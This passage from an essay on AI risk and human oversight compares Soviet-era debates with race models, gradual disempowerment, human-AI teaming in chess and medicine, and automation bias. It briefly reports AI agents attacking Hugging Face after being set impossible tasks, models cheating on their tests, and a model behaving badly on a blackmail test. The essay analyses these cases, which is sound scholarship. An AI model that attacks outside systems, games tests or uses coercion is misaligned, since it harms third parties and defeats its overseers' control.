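Some Western writers on AI also trace the danger to relations between the people who build it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its capability.

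Suppose two equally capable firms both choose a safety level of 0.9. Each has a 0.5 chance of winning, and so a 0.45 chance of winning without a disaster. If one cuts its safety to 0.8, it is sure to win, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises to 0.8. The other then has a reason to cut its safety to 0.7. If each cares only about winning, they can keep undercutting each other until there is no safety left, though both would have preferred to stay at 0.9.

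Suppose instead that one owner controls both teams and doesn't mind which finishes first. The owner gains nothing by cutting safety, so both teams can stay at 0.9 or go higher. This is probably the best case for Kol'man's reply.

Common ownership prevents a race only if the owner can make the teams stop competing. The Soviet state often could not, and sometimes it did not try. Gerovitch notes that in January 1950 it set two secret programmes competing to build a fast military computer, one at the Academy of Sciences and the other at a ministry. Common ownership within one country also does not prevent a race with another country.

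The model also assumes that any team can make its AI perfectly safe by choosing s = 1. A single patient owner would choose it, but would also need to know how to make the AI safe. The boat in the lagoon went in circles because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing, and a ministry could have made the same mistake without any rivals. Even Perimeter's sensors raised this problem. The Soviet leaders wanted to retaliate only after a nuclear attack, but a sensor detects light or a tremor, which can have other causes. A single owner with good aims would still have to solve such problems, though it would have more time to do so.

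Governments in late 2026 are trying to slow the AI race without taking over AI companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary, so a company that falls behind may be tempted to treat it lightly. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Such an agreement might reduce rivalry between states, but it would not give engineers a method for keeping AI under control.

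### When rulers stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues described a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI can do the work and the fighting, governments and companies depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. Each step towards this may look sensible to whoever takes it, and it can happen without any machine rebelling or even malfunctioning.

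Soviet critics of the early 1950s made part of this argument when they accused capitalists of wanting robots that would never strike or refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues would agree with these critics that the power to refuse protects people, and with Kol'man that the danger can lie in institutions rather than in the machine's wishes.

They disagree with Kol'man about the state, because a government that owns all the machines could need its citizens even less than a company needs its workers. Kirilenko, the Party secretary who supervised industry, once told Glushkov that he had no use for OGAS because he could raise a factory's efficiency by 5 per cent by visiting and making a speech, while Glushkov offered only 2 per cent. The comparison was silly, but Kirilenko was assuming that the workers' mood mattered. An automatic factory has no workers to motivate, so the minister in charge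 of it has no practical reason to wonder what people think.

Kulveit and colleagues also make a more modest claim than Kol'man. They argue that making each AI system do what its operator wants is not enough to keep people in charge, whereas Kol'man thought a good social order was enough. Their claim could hold even if Kol'man was wrong, because people may need both a good social order and AI systems that do what their operators want.

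### Telling the two causes apart

Most accidents with AI involve both an imperfect machine and an organization in a hurry, so a list of accidents will not show which matters more. It would help to find out what people knew beforehand. If a company's records show that staff knew of a fault but released the model anyway to keep up with a competitor, the social order is a large part of the explanation. If careful people had looked for the fault and missed it, a change of owner would probably not have helped. The new auditors could collect this evidence if the companies let them see the records.

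A public laboratory could run a more direct test by training models with the same methods as the companies, but with no product to sell and no deadline. If its models cheated on their tests as often as the companies' models did, this would count against Kol'man. Much less cheating would count in his favour, provided that the models were as capable as the companies' and that nobody had found a better training method.

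In July 2026, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face after OpenAI mistakenly set them impossible tasks. Blaming competition for that mistake would require evidence that OpenAI's staff had skipped a check to save time. Even then, competition would explain the mistake but not why the agents responded by attacking another company.

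## Does working together keep people in charge?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked without a human partner. Licklider, Fiałkowski and Dmitry Pospelov all expected people and machines to work much more closely than that, and a human partner might have noticed the attack and objected. But a partner keeps control only if they understand the work well enough to know when the machine is wrong and have time to stop it. They also have to add something to the work, or the organization has little reason to keep them.

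### What chess players added

Chess players have a long record of working with computers. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both men could consult a computer during the games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. He thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

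From 2005 to 2008, "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any mixture of people and programs. Programs were already stronger than any human, yet *Modeling the Centaur* reports that the mixed teams, known as centaurs, outperformed the best people and the best programs playing alone. After the 2005 event, Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of using it could beat a strong computer.

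The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* found more mixed results. It compares 850 performances by freestyle teams with about as many by programs alone from the same years, using a later program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the programs' errors.

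In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same chess players in ordinary, centaur (human plus computer) and computer tournaments. Success with a computer depended on a separate skill, which was unrelated, or even negatively related, to a player's ability at ordinary chess.

Suppose a player and a program disagree about 20 moves, and the program is right about 12 of them. If the player can tell which 12, overruling the program on the other eight will improve the team's play. Otherwise, the player should follow the program every time. Once the program is right about 19 of the 20, even perfect judgement improves only one move, and overruling the program on a hunch will usually make the team's play worse.

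Programs have since become much stronger. *AI in Chess* (2026) puts the gap between the best program and the best human at about 820 rating points, though this is a rough figure because people and programs seldom play each other in rated games. By the usual formula, the human could expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(820/400)), or about 0.009 points a game, which is less than one point in a hundred games. In correspondence chess, where players can consult programs for days before each move, people now probably contribute almost nothing. Chess organizers may keep human players anyway because people enjoy the game, but a company or an army might not keep people who contribute so little.

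### Better than people, worse than the machine

Chess might be a special case, since it has fixed rules and a clear winner. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) followed a preregistered plan to combine 370 results from 106 experiments on many other tasks, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Working together improved the result when people were better than the AI and worsened it when the AI was better.

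Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) covered generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Teams of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations, though only 171 results allowed this comparison. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 70 per cent of people working alone, but worse than about 64 per cent of the better partner's solo results.

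Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, as Licklider had recommended. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this does not prove the division of labour was the cause, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

An organization that cares only about performance therefore has a reason to give its staff AI, and later to replace them when the AI is better than they are. But these experiments measured performance on tasks that somebody had already chosen, so they cannot show whether a port manager is still needed to decide that fruit matters more than coal today.

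### What the medical studies compared

Two medical results from 2026 look like strong evidence for partnership and for replacement. In January, Gommers and colleagues published the final results of a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. Using AI did not increase false alarms, and it cut the reading workload by 44 per cent.

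In October Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for a system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 difficult cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 per cent with reference materials and 22 per cent without. The physicians were generalists working alone, although specialists or teams would normally handle such cases.

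The Swedish trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, and Microsoft did not test physicians working with its system. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, measured all three arrangements with 50 physicians and the older model GPT-4:

| Study and measure | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish trial, cancers detected | 73.8% | 80.5% | Not tested |
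| Microsoft, correct diagnoses in difficult cases | 36% | Not tested | 83% |
| Goh and colleagues, median score for diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |

In Goh's trial, physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that scored much higher than they did. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial in which AI did improve physicians' diagnoses, but physicians using it still showed no clear advantage over AI alone.

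The Swedish radiologists may well have contributed something the trial could not measure. In a separate study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, AI alone found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the first human reader. It would also have recalled more women for further tests, 6.5 per cent against 5.5 per cent. Somebody has to decide how many unnecessary recalls are acceptable for each additional cancer found.

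The AI in the Swedish trial also had some influence over the radiologists' attention. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to only one. This saved a lot of work, but if the AI wrongly rated a scan as low-risk, one fewer radiologist would check it.

### Agreeing with the machine

People who work with a machine can also develop automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without checking it enough.

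Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers, but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

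The most important cases for control are those where the physician was right and the AI was wrong. When none of the cited sources seemed to support the AI's answer, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The citations, which are supposed to help people check an answer, seem to have made some wrong answers more convincing. The numbers are small, and physicians already leaning towards the AI's answer may have judged its sources more generously. On the other hand, these physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, and a busy doctor might look at the AI's first.

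Training may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received ordinary ones. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

Working with AI may also weaken the skill that a person needs to overrule it. Researchers in Poland studied 19 experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Each period lasted only three months, and the patients may have differed, so the drop is early evidence, not proof, that the doctors lost skill.

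Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its advice is easy to check. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on a scan, but checking a diagnosis may take as much reasoning as making one. Pospelov's port manager has the same problem. The manager can easily check whether the machine is right about how close the coal ship is, but to notice that its model leaves out the fishermen, the manager has to think about the port without the model. Someone who has relied on the model for years may be out of practice at this.

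### Time to object

Wiener warned that people might understand a machine too late to stop it. A supervisor reading the OpenAI agents' 70,000 messages and files at one a minute, 40 hours a week, would need about 29 weeks. If the agents' attack took only hours, most of it would be over on the first day of reading. The investigators used AI programs to do the reading, which saves time but means relying on other machines.

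A person with very little time can sometimes judge a machine's warning correctly, as Petrov did, if he has a simple reason to doubt the machine and other instruments to check. A supervisor with neither would have to trust the machine or reject its warnings more or less at random.

Machines can also give people more time. The Swedish hospitals could let radiologists spend the saved hours studying the hardest scans more carefully, or employ fewer radiologists. As with Kol'man's shorter working day, the technology doesn't determine which they will do.

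### A wire into the brain

Fiałkowski hoped to avoid these problems by joining the brain to the machine. Brain implants still mainly restore abilities that people have lost, such as speech and movement. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, described a man with motor neurone disease who had electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. A computer turned his attempts to speak into text at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of the speed of ordinary conversation, with up to 97.5 per cent of the words correct.

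The computer did this partly with a language model that worked out which words the man probably meant. In 2025 the same laboratory reported a more direct system, which turned his brain signals into a voice within about a fortieth of a second. He could now interrupt people and change his tone, but listeners who heard the voice without a transcript understood only about 60 per cent of the words. The text was clearer because the machine supplied part of it. When the machine chooses a likely sentence that the man did not intend, he is in charge of what he says only if he can reject that sentence.

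A faster link to the machine would not make the person think faster. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human senses take in about a billion bits a second, but that people think and act at only about ten bits a second. If they are right, a better implant could deliver a machine's plan to the brain instantly, but the person would still need as long as before to judge it. Whether the machine waits for that judgement depends on its designers, who could just as easily make it wait for someone at a keyboard.

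An implant that sends signals into the brain could even make the machine harder to overrule. Doctors already treat Parkinson's disease by stimulating the brain with electrodes, and some patients have become more impulsive. A machine with similar effects might change the judgement its owner needs to check it.

Fiałkowski was counting on brain links arriving long before machines as capable as the brain. That order now looks unlikely, because by late 2026 machines could diagnose difficult simulated cases better than generalist physicians, while the best speech implants were still slower than speaking.

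### Supervising something better than you

There is still a good case for human oversight even if most of this evidence is right. People who disagree with a machine can be useful when they are less accurate than it is, as long as they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Three copies of a program that is right 80 per cent of the time will do no better than one copy if they always make the same mistakes.

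Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of people and AI models did better than either people or models alone across more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, because people and models made different errors. This need not contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, since a physician who adopts the AI's answer no longer provides a separate opinion. Hospitals could keep the opinions separate by asking physicians to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. But better group decisions do not put people in charge, since two programs could outvote the only doctor.

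People can also control a machine that they can't outperform. The organizers of the Swedish trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard reading, then counted the cancers each method found and those that appeared before the next screening. They did not need to understand how the AI read each scan. If the AI had missed too many cancers, the results would have given the hospitals a reason to stop using it.

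This can reveal faults that no single user would notice. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to warn them of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. A doctor who saw one alarm at a time could hardly have judged its accuracy. Sánchez reports that a study of more than 38,000 hospital stays found that the program missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alarms were false.

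Defenders of oversight should therefore put less trust in a tired person beside the machine and more in tests that people design and have the power to act on. But a test on ordinary cases may not show how a machine will behave in unusual ones, as Anthropic found when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on the blackmail test and badly elsewhere. People also have to be able to survive the failures. The Swedish researchers could wait for missed cancers to appear and count them, but nobody could have tested the Dead Hand's automatic trigger this way, because that would have required repeated nuclear wars.
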